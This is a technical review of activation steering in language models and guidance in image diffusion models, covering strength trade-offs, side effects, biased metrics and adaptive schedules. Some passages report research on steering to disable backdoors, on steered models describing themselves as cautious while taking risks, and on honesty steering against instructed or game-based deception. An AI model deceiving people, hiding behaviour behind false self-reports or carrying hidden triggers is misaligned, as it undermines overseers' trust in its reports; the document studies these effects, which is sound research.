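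In the Qwen3.5-27B sweep from the previous section, the number of harmful answers did not keep rising with strength.

| α | Coherent answers, out of 313 | Harmful and coherent | Harmful share of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 63 | 40 | 63% |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0% |

At α = 2.5, 117 answers were both harmful and coherent. That number fell to 40 at α = 3 and to zero at α = 5, as the model mostly stopped writing coherent answers. Nearly two thirds of the 63 coherent answers at α = 3 were harmful. At α = 5, only four answers were coherent, too few to show how the model would behave. A low count of harmful answers is evidence of safety only if most of the answers are coherent.

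### Lost general ability

Steering can also make a model worse at tasks unrelated to the target. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that steering at strengths of 1 and −1 reduced accuracy on MMLU by only a couple of percentage points, while large strengths degraded open-ended text. *Steering Without Side Effects* (2024) tried to remove this kind of damage by fine-tuning a model with steering applied, so that its predictions stayed close to those of the original model.

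Even modest steering can make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) measured how well steered models predicted sample answers on many topics. At a steering strength of 1, perplexity worsened on almost all the topics.

Several newer papers also found small losses on knowledge tests. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, the largest changes on MMLU and TriviaQA were typically below 5%. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) steered how models judge moral questions, and MMLU accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points as steering grew stronger in either direction. The effects were less consistent on a test of ethical judgment, which is closer to what the paper steered. One vector left overall accuracy high at every strength, while two others reduced it more noticeably at high strengths.

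*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports larger losses. A fixed push towards honesty lowered Llama 3.3 70B's MMLU accuracy by about 13 points, and a push towards compassion lowered it by about 7. At higher strengths, accuracy fell below 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. With one method that steers only some tokens, honesty steering lowered accuracy by about 16 points because the method misclassified neutral text as dishonest and steered that too. Another such method kept accuracy within about 3 points of the unsteered model's at every strength tested.

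The behavior being steered also matters. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) steered Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters by changing individual features. Making the models emotional or creative caused very large losses of accuracy on the MMLU exam, though the losses were smaller in the larger model. Simple prompts for the same behaviors preserved far more accuracy, so the paper attributes the damage mainly to the way steering changes the activations rather than to the behaviors themselves.

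Rotating activations can avoid most of the loss in accuracy on some models. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotated them through a full circle in 10-degree steps, and benchmark accuracy mostly held steady at every angle. Qwen 2.5 3B was an exception, scoring lower between 160 and 280 degrees. The paper attributes this to several features sharing the plane of rotation, another form of overlap. Some of the changes in math scores came from formatting, since the tests could mark a correct answer wrong if it was in an unexpected format.

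Steering can also cause new mistakes even when the average score improves. *CorrSteer* (2025) counted every MMLU answer that steering changed in Gemma 2 2B. One version of its method corrected 570 wrong answers on average but also spoiled 131 right ones, so about 19% of the changes were harmful. Another version changed 879 answers, while fine-tuning changed 2,724 and reached similar accuracy. The harmful share tended to be higher on tasks with longer answers, where the effects of steering accumulate.

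In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 steering methods on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They scored how clearly each answer expressed the target concept and measured side effects on fluency, knowledge, math, relevance, bias, truthfulness and refusals. Stronger steering generally increased both the target effect and the side effects. Methods that learned their intervention through training usually had a better balance between the two than methods that computed a vector directly from activations.

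No activation method expressed the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects overall. Some of the same methods had outperformed prompting on earlier benchmarks, which covered fewer kinds of damage. On the larger model, one learned method raised concept expression by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, with an average normalized loss of 0.12 across the other measures. How serious that loss is depends on whether the application needs, for example, accurate math or fluent prose, and a combined score does not separate the two.

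A steering strength chosen on one kind of prompt can give a worse balance between the target effect and answer quality on other kinds. Yang and colleagues selected one strength per method using English prompts, then tested it in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The target effect often carried over to the other languages, but answers became less fluent and less relevant to the question.

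## How the costs are measured and missed

The same change in strength can look better on one measure and worse on another, so the strength someone chooses can depend on which measure they check. *Guidance Matters* (2026) used Stable Diffusion XL to generate pictures for 30,000 captions. Raising the guidance weight from 5.5 to 9 improved the average score on HPS v2, which predicts how much people will like a picture, from 28.73 to 29.28, but worsened FID from 13.6 to 16.1.

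### Image scores that favor strong guidance

HPS v2, ImageReward and PickScore are preference models, networks trained on people's recorded choices to predict which pictures people will like best for a given prompt. Image researchers now rely heavily on these models' scores, partly because FID doesn't check whether a picture matches its prompt.

For the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse," HPS v2 rose from 31.5 at a guidance weight of 5.5 to 32.2 at 10 and 32.6 at 15. It was still 32.6 at 20, although the picture had visibly deteriorated. *Guidance Matters* suggests that scores rise because stronger guidance makes pictures match their prompts more closely, which the scores are meant to reward, and because it makes colors more saturated, and people tend to like colorful pictures.

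The researchers tested the effect of color separately by changing the saturation of 20 real photographs, which involve no guidance. HPS v2 and ImageReward scores each rose significantly with saturation for 14 of the photographs.

The evidence on PickScore is mixed. The paper's discussion lists it among the biased scores, but one plot's caption describes it as an exception. On 100 prompts, its average rose from 22.50 at a guidance weight of 5.5 to 22.64 at 8.9, fell to 22.40 at 13.5, and rose again to 22.61 at 15. PickScore therefore seems to favor a moderate increase in guidance but not a large one.

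People might prefer some of the strongly guided pictures, in which case the scores would match their taste. The paper supports its claim of damage with example pictures and FID, not with votes from people who compared pictures made at different weights. Even so, HPS v2 is a poor guide to where guidance becomes too strong if its scores haven't started to fall by a weight of 20.

Scoring pictures one at a time also can't detect a loss of variety among them. The researchers raised the weight from 5.5 to 10 in nine steps and tested each setting on OneIG-Bench, which includes a measure of diversity. The score for matching the prompt rose from 0.564 to 0.594, while diversity fell at every step, from 0.440 to 0.404.

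### How much of a gain is only stronger guidance

Many papers propose a change to the guidance rule and report that it beats ordinary guidance on preference scores. Some of these methods apply stronger guidance than their settings suggest, so they may benefit from the scores' bias toward strong guidance. *Guidance Matters* tests for this by working out each method's effective guidance weight.

Let d be the noise estimate with the prompt minus the estimate without it. At each step, the researchers subtract the estimate without the prompt from the method's final estimate, then split the result into a part along d and a part at right angles to d. The effective weight is the length of the part along d divided by the length of d. If d has length 2 and the part along d has length 18, the effective weight is 9, whatever weight the method was set to.

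The researchers average this weight over all the steps, then generate new pictures using ordinary guidance at that average weight. They count how often the method's picture scores higher than the ordinary one. The table shows six of the eight methods they tested on Stable Diffusion XL, with 3,200 prompts. The last two columns average the win rates on five scores: the three preference models, a measure of how well the picture matches the prompt, and a measure of looks alone.

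| Method | Effective γ | HPS v2 wins against γ = 5.5 | HPS v2 wins against matched γ | Average wins against γ = 5.5 | Average wins against matched γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Sampling | 12.4 | 91% | 72% | 70% | 62% |
| CFG++ | 9.1 | 83% | 66% | 61% | 53% |
| SAG | 7.4 | 80% | 64% | 60% | 53% |
| PAG | 6.0 | 68% | 65% | 53% | 51% |
| TDG | 8.3 | 67% | 47% | 56% | 48% |
| APG | 13.3 | 18% | 19% | 41% | 41% |

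Only Z-Sampling kept a clear advantage on average. It alternates between removing noise with normal guidance and putting noise back with weaker guidance, and the gap between the two guidance strengths makes the overall steering stronger. The researchers built TDG as a decoy to make their point, and tuned it to win on HPS v2. It also steers away from a copy of the prompt with half the tokens blanked out. TDG beat ordinary guidance 67% of the time at the usual weight, but lost slightly more often than it won at the matched weight.

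APG, which reduces oversaturation, lost most of its HPS v2 comparisons, as one would expect if the score rewards strong colors. But this result is doubtful because, on a smaller set of prompts, APG won only 20% of comparisons despite having a higher average HPS v2 score than ordinary guidance (28.70 against 28.51).

Matching the weight removes only part of the bias. A method that strengthened colors through the part of its push at right angles to d would still get credit for them. Z-Sampling's remaining advantage may come from this, since its FID on the 30,000 captions was 17.3, worse than ordinary guidance's 14.2 at the matched weight and 13.6 at a weight of 5.5. The test also averages over steps, so it can't distinguish a method that pushes hard early from one that pushes hard late.

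### Low perplexity in a broken text

Measures of text have blind spots of their own. Perplexity rewards predictable text, and nothing is more predictable than a loop. Suppose an answer begins with 20 ordinary tokens, each with a probability of 5%, then repeats one sentence for 180 tokens, each with a probability of 98%. Its perplexity is

exp((20 × 3.00 + 180 × 0.02) / 200) ≈ 1.4.

Its perplexity would be 20 if every token had a probability of 5%. Ahmed's story that kept returning to the rain also scored 1.4.

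Perplexity can also rise when steering works as intended. A model that has adopted pirate speech uses words to which the unsteered model assigns low probability, so perplexity rises even if the answer is excellent. A rise in perplexity is therefore a reason to read the text, though the text can still be flawed if perplexity falls.

### Multiple-choice tests and written answers

In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to use activation steering to switch off backdoors (hidden behaviors set off by a secret trigger) in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. No single steering intervention worked across a whole model family without breaking the models. The researchers warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers. This fits the persona study by Izawa and colleagues, in which MMLU scores held up after coherence had collapsed.

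Multiple-choice tests can miss the damage from steering, partly because many of them compare only the probabilities of the four answer letters and ignore every other token. If steering gives 90% of the probability to a meaningless token, 6% to the correct letter and 4% to the other three letters together, the test records a correct answer, even though a model that had to write its answer would usually produce the meaningless token.

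*Mind the Performance Gap* instead had models write out their reasoning before choosing an answer to MMLU questions. Steering reduced Llama 8B's accuracy by 18 percentage points. Part of this loss came from answers that lacked the required answer tag and were counted as wrong. Less coherent answers were also more often wrong, though the correlation was moderate (0.30). The paper used a different steering method from Izawa and colleagues, so the test format may not explain the whole difference between the two results.

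### One answer per prompt

A test that collects one answer per prompt can't show whether the model would give the same answer every time. Suppose a model has ten equally good ways to open a story and uses each 10% of the time. After strong steering, it always uses the same one. Its answers are as good on average as before, so any score based on single answers stays the same.

Sampling several answers to the same prompt reveals the loss of variety. In five tries, the original model would produce 10 × (1 − 0.9⁵), or about 4.1, different openings on average, while the steered model would produce one. This loss is why pass@100 fell in the code experiment by Sanchez and colleagues while pass@1 was still rising. It doesn't show under greedy decoding, which gives the same answer every time even without steering.

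Average scores can hide a loss of variety, even when researchers collect many answers to each question. Heyman and Vandeputte sampled ten answers to each of 20 questions but compared methods by their average scores for the trait and for coherence. A method that wrote ten near-copies could score as well as one that wrote ten different answers.

### What a model reports and what it does

A questionnaire is an easy way to check whether steering has changed a trait, but the answers may change while behavior stays the same. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters towards and away from taking risks. The models filled in one questionnaire about general personality and another about risky activities. In separate sessions, they played a game of turning over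 cards and a game of pumping up a balloon. In both games, a player can keep going for a larger reward or stop before losing it.

The researchers compared each steering vector with random vectors. They counted an effect only if it was in the intended direction and more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of the random vectors. Vectors made from descriptions of a risk-taking person, or of a matching personality, passed this test in 31 of 40 cases on the questionnaires and in none of 40 in the games.

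Increasing the strength didn't help. Across strengths from 0.5 to 8, the average effect of these vectors on the games never exceeded 1.3 standard deviations. A researcher who used the questionnaires to choose a strength could therefore pick one with no detectable effect on the games.

By contrast, vectors made from the models' own choices in the games changed play in all 16 cases but had only a weak and inconsistent effect on the questionnaires. Vectors made from instructions to take or avoid risks in the game affected both, but removing surface cues, such as a preference for larger quantities, reduced their effect on play to only 32% of its original size.

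Kocielnik and colleagues also combined a vector that changed how a model played with one that changed its questionnaire answers. By reversing the sign of one, they could make a model describe itself as cautious while it took more risks, or the other way around. Reported and actual risk-taking moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of these combinations, depending on the model.

One behavioral test isn't enough either. The vectors made from choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other. The study covers a single trait in fairly small models. It measured play by the probabilities of short answers, so it doesn't show how far the gap extends to longer tasks.

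### Comparison at equal coherence

Steering coefficients have no common unit across methods, and a method can increase adherence just by giving up more coherence. Heyman and Vandeputte address both problems by fixing a level of coherence, finding the coefficient at which each method reaches it, and comparing how strongly the answers show the trait at those coefficients.

A program finds the coefficient by binary search, starting with a range of 0 to 10 and halving it at each step. The program generates answers using the midpoint, and a judge model scores their coherence from 0 to 100. If the average score is above the target, the program searches the upper half of the range next; otherwise, it searches the lower half.

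Suppose the target coherence is 80. At α = 5, coherence is 41, which is too low, so the program tries 2.5. Coherence is then 72, still too low, so it tries 1.25. Coherence is now 91, so the answer lies between 1.25 and 2.5. The search ends after a set number of steps or when the range is narrower than 0.01, which takes ten halvings. The researchers then draw a straight line between the nearest results on either side of the target. If the trait score is 60 at a coherence of 82 and 70 at 78, they report 65 at 80.

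This procedure assumes that coherence falls steadily as α rises. If coherence dips and recovers, or if random variation between answers is large, the search can discard the half of the range that contains a better strength.

The table shows the average trait scores for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Each cell gives the score at a coherence of 80, then the score at the coherence that prompting reached. The trained vectors imitate the changes that a successful prompt makes to the activations. The token-specific versions also vary the steering strength from token to token.

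| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, one layer | 46.1 / 28.9 | 49.8 / 30.2 | 74.8 / 34.8 |
| Trained vector, one layer | 79.3 / 57.4 | 89.0 / 50.1 | 71.6 / 48.8 |
| Token-specific, one layer | 91.1 / 66.8 | 98.8 / 74.7 | 83.3 / 60.9 |
| Trained vectors, all layers | 98.9 / 95.8 | 98.9 / 91.3 | 96.1 / 83.6 |
| Token-specific, all layers | 98.6 / 92.5 | 99.2 / 96.4 | 96.8 / 83.9 |
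| Prompting | – / 91.5 | – / 95.7 | – / 71.6 |

The coherence level at which methods are compared can reverse a result. On Qwen, the difference of averages beats the trained one-layer vector at a coherence of 80 but loses to it at the coherence that prompting reaches. That level is evidently higher than 80, because every method scores lower there. The token-specific one-layer method scores 83.3 at a coherence of 80, above prompting's 71.6, but only 60.9 at prompting's coherence.

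Token-specific steering at all layers beats prompting on all three models. It was trained to imitate prompted answers, but the researchers first discarded those that were incoherent or lacked the trait, which helps explain how it can do better than prompting.

Equal coherence doesn't guarantee equal quality in other respects. AxBench uses a judge to score concept, fluency and relevance from 0 to 2, then combines the scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if any one score is low. With Gemma 2 2B, the same all-layer method scored 0.87 overall, against 0.73 for prompting. It scored much higher on concept (1.06 against 0.72) but lower on relevance (1.43 against 1.76), so its answers were more likely to stray from the question.

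### Prompting as the baseline

Users can usually change a model's behavior by asking, so steering should be compared with prompting as well as with the unsteered model. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) made both comparisons for 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B. They added difference-of-averages vectors at layer 15, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100. The table shows the average trait scores for four of their five categories.

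| Category | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a tendency the model already has but can't supply the knowledge needed to play a particular person. A vector for Marie Curie may change the tone of an answer without adding facts about her life.

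In any case, steered answers were much less coherent and relevant than prompted ones. Average coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Relevance to the question was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. So the near-equal scores on personality and misalignment don't mean steering did as well as prompting overall.

*Mind the Performance Gap* compares prompting with Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that turns a plain-language request into changes to a model's internal features. The researchers requested 14 styles, such as humorous or professional, on 171 MMLU questions. A judge scored behavior and coherence from 1 to 5.

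| Method | Llama 8B: behavior | Coherence | Accuracy | Llama 70B: behavior | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Prompting | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| Both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer changed behavior more than prompting did and caused far more damage. Llama 8B, when steered toward humor, answered only 32% of questions correctly, with a coherence of 1.4. But prompting hardly changed behavior, by 0.20 points on the smaller model and 0.02 on the larger one. Because the two methods changed behavior by such different amounts, the experiment doesn't show which does less damage for the same change.

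Prompting and steering also work together. Heyman and Vandeputte added token-specific steering at one layer to a prompt and tested it on the format and language instructions in IFEval. Accuracy rose from 72.5% to 89.8% on Phi-3 mini and from 61.8% to 85.5% on Mistral 7B, but coherence fell by 2.4 points on Phi-3 and 6 points on Mistral.

### Whether better strengths would close the gap

A defender of steering can object that these comparisons used badly chosen strengths. This objection is reasonable for *Mind the Performance Gap*, which tested only Auto Steer's default setting and acknowledges that a lower strength might have preserved more coherence and accuracy.

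By the small-push rule, halving the steering strength would keep about half the gain and a quarter of the damage. Llama 8B would then score about 3.06 for behavior, slightly above prompting, but its accuracy would be about 60%, still below prompting's 66%. The default push may be too large for the rule to hold, so only a sweep of strengths could show whether these estimates are right.

Bas and Novak swept the steering coefficient from 1 to 20 but don't state which coefficient they used to compare steering with prompting. Trait scores peaked at low to moderate coefficients, while coherence and relevance fell steadily towards zero as the coefficient rose. If the comparison used coefficients past the peak, or averaged over the whole range, weaker steering would have improved both the trait score and coherence.

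The sweep also weakens the explanation that missing knowledge accounts for the difference between categories. At their best coefficients, persona archetypes scored higher than personality traits, but they scored lower in the comparison with prompting. That lower score may therefore reflect the steering strength more than missing knowledge. Public figures did worst in both the sweep and the comparison, so missing knowledge is a more plausible explanation for them.

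The equal-coherence results suggest the reply is only partly right, because Heyman and Vandeputte searched for a suitable strength for every method. At prompting's coherence, the difference-of-averages vector, the most common kind of steering vector, still scored only 29 to 35, against 72 to 96 for prompting. Better strengths would probably have reduced the damage in the other two studies, but they don't make this kind of vector as effective as a prompt. The methods that matched or beat prompting in this comparison used trained vectors at every layer.

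## Setting the strength, and changing it as the model runs

An operator who wants one fixed strength has to find it by testing. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first raising α until the model clearly breaks down, and calling the largest value before that point α⋆. The operator then compares values between 0 and α⋆ and picks the one with the highest adherence that keeps the loss of quality within a set limit, such as a maximum rise in cross-entropy.

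### Choosing a fixed strength

This table uses invented numbers for a model steered towards caution. Adherence and coherence are scores from 0 to 100.

| α | Adherence | Coherence | Answers that loop or break off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 94 | 0% |
| 1 | 18 | 94 | 0% |
| 2 | 37 | 93 | 0% |
| 3 | 61 | 89 | 1% |
| 4 | 74 | 82 | 3% |
| 5 | 80 | 66 | 8% |
| 6 | 68 | 31 | 57% |
| 8 | 35 | 8 | 96% |

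At α = 6, more than half of the answers break down, so α⋆ is 5. Suppose the budget is a 10% drop in coherence from its unsteered value, to 84.6. Among the values in the table, 3 has the highest adherence within that budget. The operator can test values between 3 and 4. If 3.5 gives an adherence of 68 and a coherence of 86, it is a better choice than 3. An operator who considered only adherence would have picked 5 and lost almost a third of the coherence.

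The first step guards against judges that give broken text a high adherence score, as happened with politeness in the diffusion language models. Taimeskhanov and colleagues name two signs of breakdown that an operator can check without a judge: a few tokens have nearly all the probability, and the output hardly depends on the prompt. The operator can check for the second sign by comparing the next-token probabilities for two unrelated prompts.

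The second step needs more data. If coherence varies between answers with a standard deviation of 20, the average of 50 answers has a standard error of 2.8, about the same as the difference between α = 3 and α = 3.5 in the example. With 400 answers, the standard error falls to 1. The operator should also test the chosen value on new prompts, because the best of several noisy scores usually overstates how well that value works.

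### Why one number doesn't suit every input

The useful range of α differs between prompts, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest adapting α to each one. In the earlier S-curve example, an α of 2.2 raises a concept from 10% to 50%, but it raises a concept that starts at 1% to only 8%. Raising the rarer concept to 50% takes an α of 4.6, which would raise the first concept to 92%, far above the intended 50%.

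A push also helps more on some tokens than on others. Suppose a small push of αᵢ on token i adds gᵢαᵢ to the wanted quality and does cᵢαᵢ²/2 of damage. For a given total gain, the damage is lowest when αᵢ is proportional to gᵢ/cᵢ, because one more unit of gain then adds the same damage at every token. If only two tokens in ten contribute to the quality and all ten are equally sensitive, pushing just those two gives the same gain as pushing all ten equally hard, with a fifth of the damage.

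Varying the strength can also make things worse. If all the tokens have the same ratio of gain to damage, a constant strength is the best choice, and pushing half of them twice as hard would double the damage. Exact tilting is one such case, because gᵢ and cᵢ both equal the variance of the wanted quality. An adaptive method can therefore improve on a constant strength only if the ratio varies between tokens and the method can identify where it is higher.

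### Guiding only the middle steps

In image generation, the benefit of guidance varies by step. Early guidance sharply reduces the range of layouts, while guidance in the last steps changes little. In *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024) proposed guiding only the steps in between. Each step has a noise level σ, which falls from 80 to nearly 0 in their main models. The program uses the chosen weight γ while σ is between two limits and a weight of 1 the rest of the time.

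They first tried this on an artificial example with two clusters and exact denoisers instead of a trained network. With γ = 6 at every step, the samples almost entirely missed one of the clusters. Turning guidance off at high noise levels brought that cluster back. Turning it off at low noise levels saved computation and made little difference to the samples.

The table shows their results on ImageNet pictures of 512×512 pixels.

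| Model | Constant γ | FID | γ within the interval | Interval of σ | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | 1.4 | 2.23 | 2.1 | 0.28–2.90 | 1.68 |
| EDM2-XXL | 1.2 | 1.81 | 2.0 | 0.19–1.61 | 1.40 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 1.5 | 3.04 | 2.5 | 0.34–1.02 | 2.40 |

For EDM2-XXL, the best interval covered only 6 of the 32 steps. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also swept the constant weight, so a badly chosen constant doesn't explain the improvement. Recall improved while precision hardly changed, so the gain was mainly in variety. FID was also much less sensitive to the exact weight when they limited the interval.

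However, the best interval depends on the measure. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues replaced FID with a similar distance based on a newer network, DINOv2, the best setting for EDM2-XXL moved to noise levels between 0.60 and 5.00, with γ = 2.9. For Stable Diffusion XL, they chose an interval and a weight of 16 by looking at pictures. Guiding only half the steps made generation over 20% faster, because the model didn't have to run a second time without the prompt on the other half.

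Limiting guidance to an interval requires setting a lower and an upper limit as well as the strength. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues recommend finding the upper limit first, with the lower limit at zero, because the lower one has only a weak effect. They also recommend testing with 5,000 pictures before using the full 50,000. Testing each step separately works less well. When they turned guidance on or off at a single step, the harm looked smaller than it was, which suggests that it builds up over consecutive steps.

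An interval that suits one model can fail on another. In *Dynamic Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance via Online Feedback*, Papalampidi, Wiles and colleagues (2025) took a limited-interval schedule from a model similar to Stable Diffusion and applied it to Google's Imagen 3. People preferred the result to Imagen 3's default in only 27.9% of comparisons on general prompts and 19.6% on prompts for images containing text.

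An operator can also leave the guidance weight unchanged and adjust the noise from which generation starts. Li, Liu and Kawaguchi's method of doing this restored about as much recall as limiting guidance to part of the process did.

### Schedules chosen by feedback

Papalampidi and colleagues' main method chooses the weight separately at each step of generating each picture. The program runs the network once with the prompt and once without it, as usual. It then combines the two predictions using each of several weights, such as 1, 3, 7.5, 11 and 15, which takes almost no extra compute. Small evaluator networks score the candidates, and the program continues with the highest-scoring one.

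One evaluator measures how well the picture matches the prompt, and another measures how real it looks. For Imagen 3, the researchers replaced the realism evaluator with one trained on human preferences and added evaluators for written text and counting. At each step, an evaluator's weight is the relative change in its score since the previous step, so it counts most when the quality it measures is taking shape.

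The evaluators read the noisy latent directly, which adds about 1% to the computation for the Stable Diffusion–like model. Decoding every candidate into a picture first would more than quadruple the computation needed for generation. However, the researchers have to train the evaluators separately for each family of image models. Training the first one took a day and a half on 64 of Google's TPU chips.

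On the Stable Diffusion–like model, the method raised the prompt-matching score from 43.8 with the best constant weight, 7.5, to about 47, and improved FID from 25.6 to 24.8. Averaging the chosen schedules over all prompts and using that average for every picture still gave a matching score of 46.5, but FID worsened to 26.8. A single well-shaped schedule can therefore provide most of the gain in prompt matching, but the schedule had to be adjusted to each picture to avoid a loss in FID.

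People preferred the adaptive schedule to Imagen 3's default in 53.6% of comparisons on one general set of prompts and 53.8% on another. With the specialized evaluators, the rate was 55.5% for written text and 54.1% for counting. Two equally good methods would each win 50%, so these gains are small. The comparisons didn't include a constant weight tuned on the same prompts. People judged one pair of pictures at a time, so the results don't show whether the method preserves variety.

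The chosen weights support the idea that different prompts need different amounts of guidance. Prompts for written text received more, especially near the end. Prompts that required counting received less at the start, when strong guidance would favor a standard arrangement and number of objects. Simple and creative prompts received little guidance overall, while those that combined several subjects received a lot.

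### Schedules learned in advance

A model can also learn its schedule before anyone uses it. In *Adversarial Learning of Classifier-Free Guidance Schedules* (2026), Pokle, Doucet and colleagues at Google trained a small network to choose the weight from the noise level, the prompt and a few measurements of the unfinished picture. One measurement is the length of the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt.

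The training signal comes from a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish real pictures with noise added from pictures that have just gone through a guided step. The weight-choosing network learns to choose weights that leave the discriminator unable to tell the two apart. It is also rewarded when the picture matches the prompt, as scored by the image-and-text network CLIP, and penalized for large weights.

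The table compares the learned schedule with a constant weight and with an interval that Pokle and colleagues tuned for each model. The models have 740 million and 1.05 billion parameters.

| Guidance | Smaller model: FID | CLIP score | Larger model: FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.65 | 0.2742 | 24.3 | 0.2790 |
| Constant, γ = 8.5 | 29.73 | 0.3044 | 31.11 | 0.3063 |
| Limited interval | 25.57 | 0.3032 | 24.95 | 0.3042 |
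| Learned | 31.31 | 0.3048 | 31.7 | 0.3068 |

On the smaller model, constant guidance raised the CLIP score by 0.0302, and the learned schedule added only another 0.0004. The learned schedule also had the worst FID of the four methods on both models. Pokle and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator training and the CLIP reward, but FID was still 31.1 when they removed the reward.

Raising a constant weight also tends to produce a slightly higher preference score and a worse FID. The comparison includes only one constant weight, so part of the gain may come from stronger guidance, not from better timing. The tuned interval gives a much better FID but a slightly lower CLIP score. It is also simpler, since the learned schedule requires a delicate training procedure that the developer must repeat for every image model. Once trained, though, the schedule adds almost no computation.

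### Four rules for pushing activations

Adaptive activation steering replaces the constant α with a strength that depends on the current activation. Let ρ be the component of a token's activation along the steering direction, so that a higher ρ means more of the wanted quality. The four rules below set the strength using ρ or a similar quantity.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* proposes two of them. Both use a classifier trained on examples with and without the quality, which sets a boundary, m. Neither rule changes a token whose ρ is above m. Below it, Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) moves ρ to a fixed target, such as the average for texts with the quality. Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) instead adds

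2α(m − ρ),

which at α = 1 moves ρ to the same distance on the other side of the boundary.

Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS; Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the ordinary steering push on each token by a classifier's estimate of the probability that the token comes from text that needs steering. Because the classifier is separate from the push, DSAS works with many existing steering methods.

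*In-Distribution Steering* (IDS; Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) steers as strongly as it can while keeping activations within their normal range. The researchers record activations for prompts on which the model already shows the wanted behavior, and reduce them to their main directions of variation. They measure distance from the average in standard deviations, to account for activations varying more in some directions than in others. The normal range contains the 95% of recorded activations closest to the average. The squared distance of a steered activation is a quadratic in the steering strength α, so IDS can solve for the largest α that keeps the activation within the range. If no α brings it within the range, IDS uses the one that comes closest.

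The next table applies the rules to three tokens with invented values. The boundary is at ρ = 4, and texts with the quality have an average ρ of 7 with a standard deviation of 1. The constant push is 6. For DSAS, the example assumes the classifier also takes ρ as its input and gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^(ρ − 4)).

| ρ before steering | Constant push | StTP | StMP, α = 1 | DSAS | IDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
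| 1.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 9.0 |
| 3.8 | 9.8 | 7.0 | 4.2 | 7.1 | 9.0 |
| 5.0 | 11.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 9.0 |

The constant push moves the third token four standard deviations above the average, although that token needed little steering. All four adaptive rules avoid this, but they treat borderline tokens very differently. StTP pushes a token at 3.99 by 3 units and doesn't push one at 4.01, while StMP barely moves either. With only one direction, IDS moves every token to the upper edge of the normal range, which limits the damage from pushing too far but still pushes tokens that already have the quality.

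### Results for StTP and StMP

The researchers compared StTP and StMP with a well-chosen fixed strength. For each method, they searched layers and coefficients for the setting that most improved the target trait in Llama 3.3 70B while keeping coherence at least 90% of normal. The model had instructions to be dishonest or dismissive, which the steering had to overcome. At their best settings, all three methods did similarly well on single answers. Honesty scores were roughly 62 to 77 out of 100, with coherence between 87 and 89.

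The methods differed more in their side effects. The fixed push reduced scores on all three tests of general ability. StTP caused the 16-point loss on MMLU under honesty steering because it moves neutral text below the boundary all the way to its target. StMP largely avoided that loss because it hardly moves text just below the boundary.

StTP was more effective than StMP on separate tests of honesty. On MASK, which tests whether models will lie under pressure, StTP raised Llama's score from 53.6% to 81.2%, and StMP raised it to 75.5%. In a version of the game *Among Us*, where two impostors try to deceive the rest of the crew, steering only the impostors towards honesty raised the crew's win rate from 49% to 95% with StTP and to 80% with StMP. Steering also worked on a copy of the model that had become less honest after training on risky financial advice. Using a vector made from the original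 model, StTP raised the copy's MASK score from 46.2% to 79.4%, and StMP raised it to 74.6%.

The rule that made the model more honest also damaged its general knowledge more, which is the usual trade-off. The main results on these honesty tests cover only StTP and StMP, so they don't show how well steering at a fixed strength would have worked.

### Results for DSAS

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues made the broadest comparison with fixed strengths. They steered three small models away from toxic language and varied the strength from 0 to 10, with and without DSAS. At any given level of toxicity, the models kept higher MMLU accuracy and lower perplexity with DSAS than without it.

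The table shows the lowest toxicity each method reached without raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3%. CAA adds the usual difference-of-averages vector, and LinEAS learns a separate scaling and shift for each number in the activation.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
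| CAA | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| LinEAS | 9.8% | 6.5% | 15.6% |
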